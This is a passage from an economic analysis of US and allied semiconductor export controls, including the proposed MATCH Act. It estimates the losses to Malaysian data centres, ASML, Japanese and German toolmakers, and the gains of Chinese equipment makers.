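Investors and banks reacted before BIS published the rule. Between 10 and 13 November, YTL Power, whose data centre business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion (about US$1.3 billion). Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. These figures reflect both fear of new US controls and the Megaspeed scandal. Investors were trying to work out how much of YTL's business depended on Megaspeed, so the fall in its shares is a poor measure of what licensing costs.

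A large amount of business is at risk. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, more than a third of its total approved investment. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Some of that capacity serves social media and online shopping, which the exemption for recommender systems may protect. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" but had not left, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding.

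A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project gave Mustaffa a much gloomier estimate, that up to half of the contracted future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The former manager said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, and had set aside half of that capacity for Chinese customers they hoped to attract. Some of those data centres might never have opened even without the rule, so the estimate probably overstates how much capacity will be lost because of it.

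Most of the cost, whatever its size, will come later, because many of Malaysia's 117 approved projects have yet to buy their chips. Together, the 117 projects could eventually need about 23.5 gigawatts, more than 16 times the industry's estimate of current capacity. Zafrul Aziz, a former trade minister, also expects little effect in the short term but wants more clarity from Washington, according to Malaysiakini's *US licensing rules for Nvidia chips unlikely to affect Malaysia* (9 December 2026). Data centres already running with large Chinese customers have less time, because their 90 days end in February.

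## What equipment makers in partner economies lose

When a partner government tightens its controls, equipment makers most obviously lose sales of new machines to China. Controls can also end repair and upgrade work, delay deliveries that officials later approve, and add compliance costs. Lower profits may leave less money for research. The total loss depends on how much of a firm's Chinese business the controls cover and how much of that business the firm can replace elsewhere.

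### How a control turns into a loss

If the Dutch government refuses a licence to export an immersion lithography machine to China, ASML loses that order but still has the machine, or the factory time to build a different one. If it delivers either machine to a chipmaker in Taiwan or South Korea within the same year, its annual revenue barely changes. If no other buyer appears, ASML loses the full price.

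Toolmakers can also lose orders that the controls allow. A fab's machines have to work together, so a fab that can't get enough immersion lithography machines has less use for the older lithography, etching and cleaning machines it would have bought with them.

Servicing income is harder to replace. If a Chinese fab loses its service contract, ASML could send the engineers to a South Korean fab instead, but that brings in revenue only if the South Korean fab needs more help than it already gets. The loss also recurs every year that the Chinese fab's machine would have stayed in use.

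That income might never come back, even if governments later lifted the ban. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argues that other technicians would soon take over the repairs and that Chinese firms would keep the skills they gained, according to 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). Fouquet has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. IO+ reports a less optimistic view of Chinese abilities, in which the fabs would produce a growing number of faulty chips within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Both could be true if the fabs struggled for a year or two but then learned to manage without ASML.

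A slow licence decision usually delays revenue rather than eliminating it. If a machine due in November ships in February, the revenue appears in the next year's accounts, though the manufacturer has already paid for the parts and labour. If a €60 million machine waits six months and the firm borrows at 6 percent a year, the delay costs €1.8 million in interest. That is small compared with the price of the machine, but a buyer who can't get a firm delivery date may cancel the order.

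Licence paperwork probably costs ASML little, since the Dutch government expected few applications. Tracing the American parts and chips inside a machine takes more work, and it burdens small suppliers more because they have fewer sales to spread the cost across.

Lost sales could later shrink research budgets, because toolmakers pay for much of their research out of sales. Tokyo Electron shows little sign of this so far. In June 2025, almost two years after Japan's controls took effect, the company was planning to spend ¥1.5 trillion on research and development over five years and hire 10,000 engineers, according to TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm. A much larger loss of Chinese sales might still force the company to cut back.

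### How much equipment makers sell in China

Reports of ASML's dependence on China often disagree because some give China's share of machine sales and others give its share of all revenue, including servicing. The Dutch broadcaster NOS calculated that ASML had earned €27 billion in China over three years, between 26 and 36 percent of its total revenue, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The widely quoted figure of 41 percent for 2024 is above that range, so it is almost certainly the share of machine sales. The same difference may explain why IO+ puts China's share in 2025 at 33 percent and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts it at 27 percent.

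The annual figures for ASML in the table come from TrendForce's *U.S. Proposes to Tighten China Chip Tool Exports* (2026), and the forecast comes from ASML.

| Company and period | China's share |
|---|---|
| ASML, 2024 | 41% |
| ASML, 2025 | 33% |
| ASML, January to March 2026 | 19% |
| ASML, April to June 2026 | 14% of machine sales |
| ASML, July to September 2026 | 23% of machine sales |
| ASML, forecast for all of 2026 | About 20% of total revenue |
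| Tokyo Electron, January to March 2025 | 34% |
| Tokyo Electron, year to March 2026 | 34.1% of total revenue |

China's share of ASML's sales appears to have fallen sharply, but the company's sales there in euros have fallen much less. In October 2025 Fouquet expected them to "decline significantly" in 2026 from very strong levels in 2024 and 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). Sales elsewhere then grew much faster than the company had planned. ASML now forecasts total revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). A fifth of that is about €8.9 billion, close to the €9 billion a year ASML averaged in China over the three years NOS counted.

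ASML (2026) gave much the same explanation in July. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that China's share had stayed at about 20 percent while the company's expected total sales had risen, and that the extra Chinese demand came mainly from makers of logic chips for the domestic market. A fall in China's share therefore doesn't mean that controls have cost ASML an equal part of its sales.

American firms also kept selling a great deal in China under stricter rules. In the first quarter of 2025, China provided 31 percent of Lam Research's revenue, 26 percent of KLA's and 25 percent of Applied Materials', compared with 27 percent of ASML's. US controls had been in force for more than two years by then, but they still allowed sales of many machines to plants making older chips. If partner governments copied the US controls exactly, their firms would probably keep part of their Chinese business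 too.

### Stockpiling

Chinese buyers who expect a ban order machines early, so the seller's revenue rises before the control takes effect and falls afterwards. Comparing the year before the control with the year after therefore gives a misleading estimate of the damage.

Suppose a Chinese chipmaker normally buys ten machines a year. It hears that a control is coming and buys 16 this year, including six it had planned to buy next year. If the control then blocks nothing, the chipmaker buys only four next year. Its purchases fall by 75 percent, although the seller delivers the usual 20 machines over the two years and loses nothing.

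If the control instead blocks every sale, purchases fall from 16 to zero. Over the two years, the seller has delivered 16 machines instead of 20, a loss of four, although the one-year drop is 16. The full loss of ten machines a year starts only in the third year. Stockpiling therefore makes the first year of a control look worse for the seller than it is, and postpones much of the loss.

For ASML, 2024 is a particularly poor baseline because Chinese customers took far more immersion machines than usual that year. Sales to them would have declined even without export controls once they had the machines they wanted, so using 2024 as the baseline wrongly attributes that decline to the controls.

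ASML instead attributes the surge to working through a large backlog of orders from Chinese customers, whom it says it had "underserved" before 2022, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. Dassen also dismissed concerns about stockpiling in October 2025, Parameter reported. A backlog could well explain part of the increase, but the timing of other purchases suggests stockpiling. China's equipment imports jumped in June and July 2023, just before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

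Chinese buyers may be stocking up again because of the MATCH Act. ASML's machine sales in China roughly doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, from about €0.9 billion to €1.9 billion. But single quarters are a weak guide, because a few deliveries can change the total. China's share of ASML's sales also jumped in the third quarter of 2025, from 27 to 42 percent according to TrendForce, before the bill was introduced. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Fouquet expects construction of new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond. If he is right, some of the recent orders reflect real growth.

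Stockpiling by Chinese fabs reduces what a later ban on new sales would cost ASML, but it increases the servicing revenue at risk. By early 2026 the fabs had imported about 343 of ASML's immersion machines, according to an estimate quoted by 虎嗅网, though some may no longer be running. About 270 were NXT:1980i models. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the usual estimate of the servicing revenue at risk at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. If all of it came from those 343 machines, each would bring in roughly $3 million to $4.4 million a year. At that rate, the 90 machines that arrived in 2024 would add $260 million to $390 million a year in servicing revenue.

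### Calculating the loss

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the revenue a firm would lose in one year:

loss = affected machine sales × (1 − share resold elsewhere) + lost servicing

Suppose a firm earns 100, of which 15 comes from selling affected machines in China and 4 from servicing there. If it sells half of those machines to other buyers within the year, it loses 15 × 0.5 + 4, or 11.5. If it sells none of them elsewhere, it loses 19. Even if it sells all of them elsewhere at the same price, it loses the 4 from servicing.

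The formula leaves out the lower prices that other buyers may pay for the machines, the orders that Chinese fabs may cancel for products no control covers, and the servicing work that the firm may be able to keep under licence. Because of the stockpiling problem, it works best for a year when Chinese customers would have bought normal quantities.

The midpoint of ASML's 2026 revenue forecast is €44.5 billion. ASML does not report Chinese immersion sales separately in its forecast, so the calculation needs a low and a high estimate. The low estimate uses figures from analysts cited by CNBC, who estimated that the older lithography machines covered by the bill provide 10 to 15 percent of ASML's sales and that about half of those sales are in China. At 10 percent, the Chinese sales would be 5 percent of revenue, or €2.2 billion.

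The high estimate is about $6 billion a year, or €5.1 billion at $1.18 to the euro. It is based on an IO+ report that Chinese firms bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. This is probably too high for a normal year because firms were stockpiling during that period and the total may include dry machines. The usual range for servicing, $1 billion to $1.5 billion, is about €0.85 billion to €1.3 billion.

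| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Affected machine sales in China | €2.2 billion | €5.1 billion |
| Servicing in China | €0.85 billion | €1.3 billion |
| Loss if ASML resells no machines | €3.1 billion (7% of revenue) | €6.4 billion (14%) |
| Loss if ASML resells half | €2.0 billion (4%) | €3.8 billion (9%) |
| Loss if ASML resells all | €0.85 billion (2%) | €1.3 billion (3%) |

If ASML resold half the machines, it would lose between 4 and 9 percent of its revenue. On the high estimate, the loss would range from 14 percent if it resold none to 3 percent if it resold all of them.

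Profit falls by a larger percentage than sales because many costs stay the same. ASML expects a gross margin of about 56 percent in 2026, which means it keeps about 56 cents of each euro of sales after the cost of making and servicing its machines. At that margin, losing €2.0 billion to €3.8 billion of sales would leave it €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion less for research, overheads, taxes and payments to shareholders.

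### Published estimates for the MATCH Act

Published estimates of ASML's loss range from about 5 percent of revenue to nearly all of its sales in China. They differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the ban and how ASML could respond.

| Source of the estimate | What it assumes | Effect on ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts cited by CNBC, April 2026 | ASML loses its Chinese sales of older lithography machines | Revenue about 5% lower |
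| JPMorgan, April 2026 | The original bill becomes law | Earnings per share up to 10% lower |
| Bank of America | A complete Chinese ban on immersion machines and related services, with no replacement sales | Revenue 14–15% lower; operating profit 16–17% lower |
| JPMorgan, November 2026 | The MATCH Act becomes law; the estimate is for 2028 | Revenue about 10% lower; earnings per share about 12% lower |
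| Critics cited by IO+, October 2026 | ASML loses nearly all its Chinese business | Up to $9 billion in lost sales |

In November, IO+ attributed the Bank of America figures to Dassen, as a warning about a full ban on servicing. But Investing.com's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* attributes them to Bank of America and describes a ban on both machines and services. Investing.com's attribution is more convincing, because servicing in China is far too small to account for 14 percent of ASML's revenue.

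The bank's figures are gross, meaning they don't account for machines that ASML could sell to other customers instead. They are close to the 14 percent in the high estimate above, which also assumes no resales. If Bank of America measured the loss against ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the loss would be about €4.7 billion, or less than 11 percent of the revenue ASML expects in 2026. Because ASML is growing so fast, the percentage depends on which year's revenue is used.

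Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's November estimate is for 2028. The date matters because any law passed in December 2026 would still give partner governments months to respond. In the bank's worst case, ASML would lose half its revenue from servicing immersion machines in China, whereas the calculation above assumes it would lose all of that revenue.

The bank also expects Chinese demand for some other equipment to fall by about a third in its worst case. Nieuws.nl describes this equipment as advanced, but Pascoe (2026), in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*, describes it as less advanced. Pascoe's description seems more likely, because fabs that can't buy immersion machines will need fewer older machines too. Pascoe also puts China at around half of ASML's current revenue, far above the company's own forecast of 20 percent.

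The $9 billion figure is close to ASML's entire expected Chinese revenue for 2026, about $10.5 billion at the same exchange rate. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, told parliament in November that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all if the bill passed. Losing immersion machines and their servicing would fall well short of that, because the bill's countrywide controls would still leave out many dry DUV machines. ASML could lose the rest of its Chinese business if Chinese customers or the Chinese government turned against it in response.

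ASML objects mainly on other grounds. Dassen points out that the bill would restrict technology that is already eleven years old, and warns that it might lead Chinese firms to copy Western machines faster (Nieuws.nl, *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod*, 2026). If they succeeded, ASML would also lose sales that the controls allow, a risk the one-year estimates don't fully capture.

### Tokyo Electron and other Japanese firms

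Tokyo Electron depends more on China than ASML does, but it is less clear which part of its business the latest version of the bill threatens. The company makes machines for cryogenic etching, a method of cutting very deep holes at low temperatures, and the original bill would have banned their export to China. A later version dropped that countrywide ban, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026), so the main risk now comes from controls on particular customers, such as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and on servicing their plants.

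Tokyo Electron's service division, which also sells parts and modifies machines, brought in ¥626 billion worldwide in the year to March 2026, 16 percent more than the year before. If China's share of that revenue matched its share of the company's total revenue, the division's sales to China would be about ¥213 billion ($1.3 billion), in the same range as ASML's servicing revenue at risk. But the controls would cover only some Chinese customers, so Tokyo Electron could expect to keep part of those sales.

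Nikon also makes immersion machines and would face the same kind of countrywide control as ASML, though on a much smaller scale. Screen Holdings, which makes wafer-cleaning machines, and Kokusai Electric, which makes deposition and heat-treatment machines, are in a position more like Tokyo Electron's. ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, already needs Dutch licences for some products. Its losses would depend on which products US officials put on the final list.

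The combined Chinese sales of Tokyo Electron, Screen, Kokusai Electric, Advantest and Disco fell by about ¥200 billion ($1.2 billion), or 12 percent, to ¥1.47 trillion in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. It was the first drop the five firms had recorded.

### Zeiss and Trumpf

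German suppliers can lose revenue even if they sell nothing directly to China. Zeiss makes the lenses for ASML's immersion machines, so if ASML cancels the sale of a machine and finds no other buyer, Zeiss loses the lens sale. The German government has joined the Dutch effort to stop the bill partly for this reason, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网).

A supplier's exposure is hard to find in its accounts. A lens that Zeiss sells to ASML counts as a sale to a Dutch customer, even if the finished machine goes to China. The same formula applies, so if ASML resells half its affected machines, Zeiss keeps about half of the related lens sales. Zeiss would also lose any work on replacement optics for machines already in China.

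Trumpf, another German company, has much less to lose from a ban on immersion machines. It supplies the lasers for EUV machines, which ASML has never shipped to China. Trumpf would suffer mainly if ASML's losses became large enough to slow its investment in EUV.

### Separating the effect of controls from other changes

The figures so far are sales records or forecasts, which can't isolate the effect of a control. To isolate it, researchers have to estimate what the same firms would have sold without the control. One common method compares affected firms with similar unaffected ones, before and after a rule takes effect. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did this in 2024 for American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. They found that the affected suppliers' market value, bank lending, profits and employment fell. Those results don't necessarily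 apply to partner firms, because some of them gained orders when their American competitors had to leave.

Japan's recent sales figures offer a rough comparison of this kind. Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric make machines in the categories that Japan has controlled since 2023, and their combined sales to China fell by nearly 20 percent in the year to March 2026. Advantest and Disco make machines for testing and cutting finished chips. Advantest's sales to China grew by roughly 20 percent over the same period, and Disco's by nearly 10 percent.

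The timing makes it hard to attribute the difference to export controls. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023, and the five firms' combined sales in China did not fall in either of the next two financial years, though stockpiling could have delayed the decline. Chinese toolmakers have also improved, and AI chips need a lot of testing and packaging, which helps Advantest and Disco regardless of the export rules. A proper study would need sales data by product and customer, to compare a controlled deposition machine with an uncontrolled one sold to the same fab.

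Share prices avoid some of these problems because they react to news within hours or days. ASML's shares fell by as much as 4.7 percent after lawmakers unveiled the MATCH Act in April, and closed 4.1 percent down, according to the financial website Circlo. Investors were not certain that the bill would pass, so the fall reflects both the expected loss and its likelihood:

fall in share price ≈ rise in the probability of the law × loss of value if it passes

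If investors believed the law would reduce ASML's value by 10 percent, a fall of 4.1 percent would mean the news had raised their estimate of the law's chances by about 41 percentage points. If they expected a 20 percent loss, the rise would be only about 20 points. It is impossible to tell from the share price alone which case is right. A careful study would also subtract the movement of the wider market that day and check whether Tokyo Electron and other exposed firms fell more than firms with little business in China.

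### Whether AI demand makes up for the losses

ASML is growing quickly despite the controls. In the third quarter of 2026, it had record sales of €11.7 billion and a profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). The midpoint of its forecast implies that revenue will rise by about 36 percent for the year. With that growth, a loss of 4 to 9 percent might seem easy to absorb.

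AI demand replaces ASML's lost Chinese sales only when another customer takes a machine that would otherwise have gone to China, so growth alone doesn't show that the firm has replaced them. TSMC and other chipmakers would have ordered EUV machines for AI chips whether or not ASML could sell immersion machines to China. If ASML could have filled both sets of orders, refusing the Chinese ones still leaves it poorer than it would have been.

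While immersion machines are scarce, ASML could quite likely sell those ordered by Chinese customers to other buyers and lose little machine revenue. It expected to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025, and had to speed up production to do so. Memory makers want more of them for their newest chips, and customers generally expect equipment shortages to last until at least 2028.

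The protection weakens as ASML expands. In July it was looking into raising its immersion capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and again in 2028, which would take annual output from 130 machines to about 169 and then 220. Suppose customers want 200 machines in each of those years, 50 of them for China. In 2027 ASML could build only 169, so a ban on Chinese sales would leave it selling 150 machines instead of 169. In 2028 it could build all 200, so it would lose all 50 Chinese sales. A control that seems almost free during a shortage can therefore become expensive once the shortage ends. JPMorgan's 10 percent estimate is for 2028, when the expansion could already have eased some of the shortage.

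Another limit is the type of machine. Most of the immersion machines that China has imported are NXT:1980i models, while ASML says the newest memory chips need "advanced immersion". A South Korean memory maker may not want a 1980i that a Chinese fab ordered. ASML can build a newer model instead if it has enough notice and the right parts, but a machine already finished for a Chinese customer may be harder to sell to another buyer.

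ASML's worldwide revenue from servicing and upgrades rose from €2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (ASML, 2025) to €3.3 billion a year later. Much of the increase came from customers paying for upgrades to get more chips out of machines they already had, and from servicing the growing number of EUV machines. Servicing in China is usually estimated at less than a tenth of this business at its current annual rate, so ASML could lose all of it to a ban and still report growth. The lost revenue would still be a cost of the ban, because customers elsewhere would have bought the same upgrades without it.

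Japanese toolmakers are benefiting from AI as well. Their industry association forecast in July that sales of Japanese-made chipmaking equipment would rise by 26 percent to ¥6.55 trillion in the year to March 2027, and by another 13 percent the year after. The first increase is about ¥1.35 trillion, nearly seven times the fall in the five firms' Chinese sales the year before. Whether this growth replaces lost Chinese sales depends on whether factories have spare capacity. If Tokyo Electron is building as many machines as it can, it can sell those it would have sent to China to another customer, but if it could have filled both orders, it loses a sale by refusing the Chinese one, even in a record year.

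## Which competitors take the lost business

A toolmaker that loses a Chinese order may still sell the same machine elsewhere, because if the Chinese fab never opens, a fab in another country may make the chips instead. When Peter Wennink ran ASML, he said that if China were shut out, "The fabs would be built somewhere else" (quoted in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, 2025). The loss is worse when a rival supplies the Chinese fab, because the rival also gains the servicing work and the experience, and can put the profit into its next machine. Dutch and Japanese firms can benefit from controls that bind only American firms, but if the controls bind all of them, the orders are left to Chinese toolmakers.

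### American firms against Dutch and Japanese ones

The House committee used sales data from the five largest toolmakers to identify their sales to Chinese companies that were on a US restriction list at the time. The three American firms sold such companies $786 million of equipment in 2024, 56 percent less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, together more than triple the two firms' sales to such companies in 2022. On those figures, the American share of the five firms' sales to restricted companies fell from more than half in 2022 to about 16 percent in 2024.

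ASML has no American rival in lithography, so much of that shift was not a transfer of orders. Excluding ASML, the American share in 2024 would be 39 percent. Overall Chinese buying was also rising fast. Restricted customers' share of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue grew by half, so the tripling in sales to those customers also reflects at least a doubling of the two firms' total Chinese revenue.

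The American firms also kept more of this trade than their sales to listed companies indicate, because some of it moved to buyers that Washington had not yet listed. Lam's sales to listed companies fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, but its sales to all the companies that the United States had restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. Although the rules were stricter for American firms, two of them earned 20 percent of their 2024 revenue from that group, about the same share as ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together earned 19 percent.

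National market shares are harder to measure, because customs data record the country a machine came from, not its maker's nationality. According to trade data in *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (David and Stewart, 2024), Japan supplied 26 percent of China's $42.5 billion of equipment imports in 2023, the first full year of the American controls. The Netherlands supplied 18 percent, Singapore 16 percent and the United States 14 percent. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that direct imports from the United States had dropped to about $2 billion by 2025, less than from either Singapore or Malaysia. Yet Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025. They had expanded production in Southeast Asia, so direct imports from the United States understate American firms' sales.

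Japan is a better comparison. Analysts at the equity research firm Bernstein tracked Japan's share of China's equipment imports from 2021 to 2025 (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Japan Semi Equipment*). They also adjusted for the fall in the yen, which lowered the dollar value of Japanese machines. The table adds the committee's figures for restricted customers, and Chinese firms' share of their home market from the committee (2020) and Bernstein (2024 and 2025).

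| Share | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese firms, of China's equipment imports | 30% (2021) | 26% (2024), 23% (2025) |
| The same, adjusted for the yen | 28% (2021) | 31% (2024), 26% (2025) |
| American firms, of the five largest toolmakers' sales to restricted customers | More than half (2022) | 16% (2024) |
| Chinese firms, of all equipment bought in China | 6% (2020) | 16% (2024), 21% (2025) |

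After adjustment for the yen's exchange rate, Japan's share of China's chipmaking equipment imports averaged 28.1 percent in 2021–23 and 28.6 percent in 2024–25. These averages show little sign that the American controls shifted a large part of the market to Japan. Japan may still have gained on the United States, because a surge in Dutch lithography sales increased total imports and so held down every other country's share. The Dutch firm ASML had little room to increase its share of China's market for DUV machines, which was already 95 percent in 2021, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper.

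Company sales show a clearer Japanese gain. Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue grew by 25 percent a year between 2018 and 2024, nearly quadrupling, while Lam's grew by 15 percent a year and Applied Materials' by 12 percent. In *China Semicap*, Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to Chinese fabs' wish to replace American suppliers first. That wish and most of the period predate the US controls of October 2022. The pattern changed in 2025, when Lam's Chinese revenue rose by 36 percent while Tokyo Electron's fell by 20 percent and Applied Materials' by 12 percent. Lin and colleagues think this was mainly because most of the new demand came from makers of advanced logic chips, who buy more from Lam.

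### The argument over equal terms

American supporters of alignment say that American toolmakers lose sales because of a security policy while foreign competitors profit from it. The House committee wants toolmakers in all allied countries to bear the "short-term pain" equally, and singles out Tokyo Electron because it competes directly with American firms. McGuire told Congress that gaps in allied controls shift market share away from American companies. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List cannot buy American components, but that European and Japanese suppliers can replace many of them.

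The Dutch can reasonably reply that the same rules cost some countries' firms more than others. A ban on immersion lithography machines falls almost entirely on ASML and costs American toolmakers no lithography sales. The committee itself describes ASML as "effectively unchallenged" by American firms in lithography.

American firms dominate other kinds of machine to a similar degree. In 2024 they held 86 and 78 percent of the world market for two common kinds of deposition machine, and 60 percent for machines that polish wafers flat, according to *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Partner firms sell little in these markets, which limits how much business they can take over.

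The complaint is therefore weakest for lithography and strongest for etching, where American firms had 59 percent of the world market and Japanese firms 29 percent. Even in etching, alignment would not give the American firms their sales back. If Japan barred Tokyo Electron from selling an etching machine to SMIC, Lam would still need a US licence that it probably could not get. Tokyo Electron would lose the order, most likely to a Chinese company such as Naura or AMEC.

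### Removing American parts and shipments

Some Chinese buyers are less willing to buy American products because US jurisdiction applies to them. According to a Nikkei Asia report cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American suppliers in 2019, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time. Industry sources told CSIS that by 2024 Chinese customers were requiring both American and foreign toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and to keep US citizens out of their supply chains.

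American toolmakers responded by moving production. In 2021 the three largest sold $1.60 of equipment in China for every $1 of equipment exported there from the United States, and by 2024 they sold $3.10. CSIS's sources said much of this shift began as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to exports from the United States. Rick Wallace, the chief executive of KLA, told investors in 2020 that he understood a new rule to affect the tools the company made in California. KLA also had factories in Singapore and Israel.

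CSIS identifies no Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that has redesigned a machine to escape US law. The closest example among partner firms in its study is an unnamed Japanese executive who planned "duplicate supply chains", one for each bloc. Redesigning has had little point since December 2024, given the exemption for Dutch and Japanese exporters and the rule on chips made with American tools.

### How a control can strengthen Chinese toolmakers

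Before the controls, a Chinese fab manager had little reason to try a local etching machine. The imported one worked, and a bad machine can ruin wafers worth far more than the savings on its price. Export controls, or the fear of them, can make a mediocre local machine with assured delivery more valuable than an excellent import that may not arrive.

The local toolmaker then wins an order it would once have lost. The fab runs the new machine on thousands of wafers and reports the faults, and the toolmaker uses the revenue to pay engineers to fix them. The next model may be good enough for fabs that make older chips. These fabs can still buy foreign machines but may prefer a cheaper local one. After they have used the machine for some years, the toolmaker may be able to sell it abroad.

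Hwatsing accounts for almost all of China's gains in the market for polishing machines. China's share of world sales of these machines jumped from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, just after the American controls began. SMIC, YMTC and other leading Chinese chipmakers use Hwatsing's equipment, which helps the company's research. Applied Materials, the market leader, was the main foreign firm exposed.

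The House committee accepts that Chinese toolmakers need customers to learn from, but it favors broad controls. It argues that narrow controls help these toolmakers most, because they can copy a few machines at a time while foreign equipment keeps Chinese fabs running. Under broad controls, it contends, they would have to replace every kind of machine at once, with fewer working fabs in which to test the replacements. This argument is plausible for the machines that are hardest to make, but broad controls are riskier for etching and deposition, where Chinese firms already have products to sell.

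Beijing also guarantees some of the demand for Chinese tools. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* (2026) describes an unofficial requirement that domestic tools make up half of the equipment for new capacity. Li's *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that YMTC is aiming for 70 percent, though it still depends on foreign machines for its most advanced memory. Partner firms would lose these orders even if their governments did not tighten controls further.

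Nine of China's ten listed chip toolmakers increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent, but most did not improve their gross margins (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Wang Zhiyue, head of the secretariat at a Chinese equipment association, said in November that dozens of firms were making much the same machines (Yicai Global, 2026, *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*). A price war leaves less money for research, although state funds can make up some of the difference and mergers may eventually end it.

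### Chinese progress by machine type

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market varies widely by type of machine. The first two columns of figures come from Lin and colleagues, and the third comes from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), an update of CSET's analysis.

| Machine type | Chinese firms' share of purchases in China, 2025 | Growth in their sales, 2025 | Chinese firms' share of the world market, 2025 |
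|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 31% | 37% | 10.2% (all etching and cleaning) |
| Deposition | 27% | 67% | 9.8% |
| Ion implantation | 13% | 86% | Up 2.8 points in a year |
| Inspection and measurement | 10% | 63% | – |
| Polishing | – | 33% | 12.6% |
| Lithography | Low single digits | Little progress | 0.2% |
| All types | 21% | – | – |

The market research firm Yole Group similarly estimates more than 30 percent for deposition, etching and polishing in 2025, and about 12 percent for ion implantation and inspection.

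Some reports put the overall Chinese share much higher, at 35 percent. That is the share of machines installed in China's fabs, while the Chinese share of spending on new equipment was about 23 percent, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. The gap makes sense because the most expensive machines are still foreign. But the installed share supposedly rose from 25 percent in a single year. If half of all new machines had been Chinese, the total number in the fabs would have had to grow by two-thirds to produce that rise. The 35 percent figure more likely describes machines installed during 2025. Spending is the better measure of what foreign firms are losing.

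According to the Korean report, a worldwide equipment shortage contributed to the increase as well as the controls, because Chinese buyers turned to local suppliers when foreign ones could not deliver. It warns that South Korean toolmakers could lose export sales as a result.

Chinese toolmakers show little sign so far of winning much business abroad. Dai and colleagues estimate that China bought about 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2025. If Chinese toolmakers supplied 27 percent of China's deposition purchases, they would hold about 11 percent of the world market without exporting anything, more than the 9.8 percent that CSET reports. The same calculation for etching gives 13 percent. These comparisons are rough because China's share of demand differs between machine types, but home sales alone could explain all of the Chinese toolmakers' gains.

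Japanese firms are more exposed to this competition than ASML is. Tokyo Electron's main products include etching and deposition machines, where Chinese suppliers are strongest. Dai and colleagues say Screen lost share in China in 2025 partly because local cleaning machines had become more credible. They expect Japanese firms to recover some ground as customers resume ordering, and note that Tokyo Electron has become more vocal about raising prices in China for tools that local firms still struggle to replace.

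### Lithography

China began making its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026, according to *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026). The manufacturer, a state-owned company founded in Shanghai in 2023, planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027 (*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). The news took about $44 billion off ASML's market value. That was more than four times the company's expected Chinese revenue for the year, so investors were evidently worried about more than near-term orders.

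Five machines is very few compared with ASML's yearly output, but 20 would at least match the number Chinese fabs bought from ASML each year before they began stockpiling. The Chinese machines would also have to print accurately every day on a busy production line, which may take years. China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it has not produced any chips.

This progress could also affect the MATCH Act, since its test for a key chokepoint depends on what China can make in high volume. A successful Chinese immersion machine would weaken the case for keeping ASML's machines out of China, but ASML would then have to compete with it for any sales it regained.

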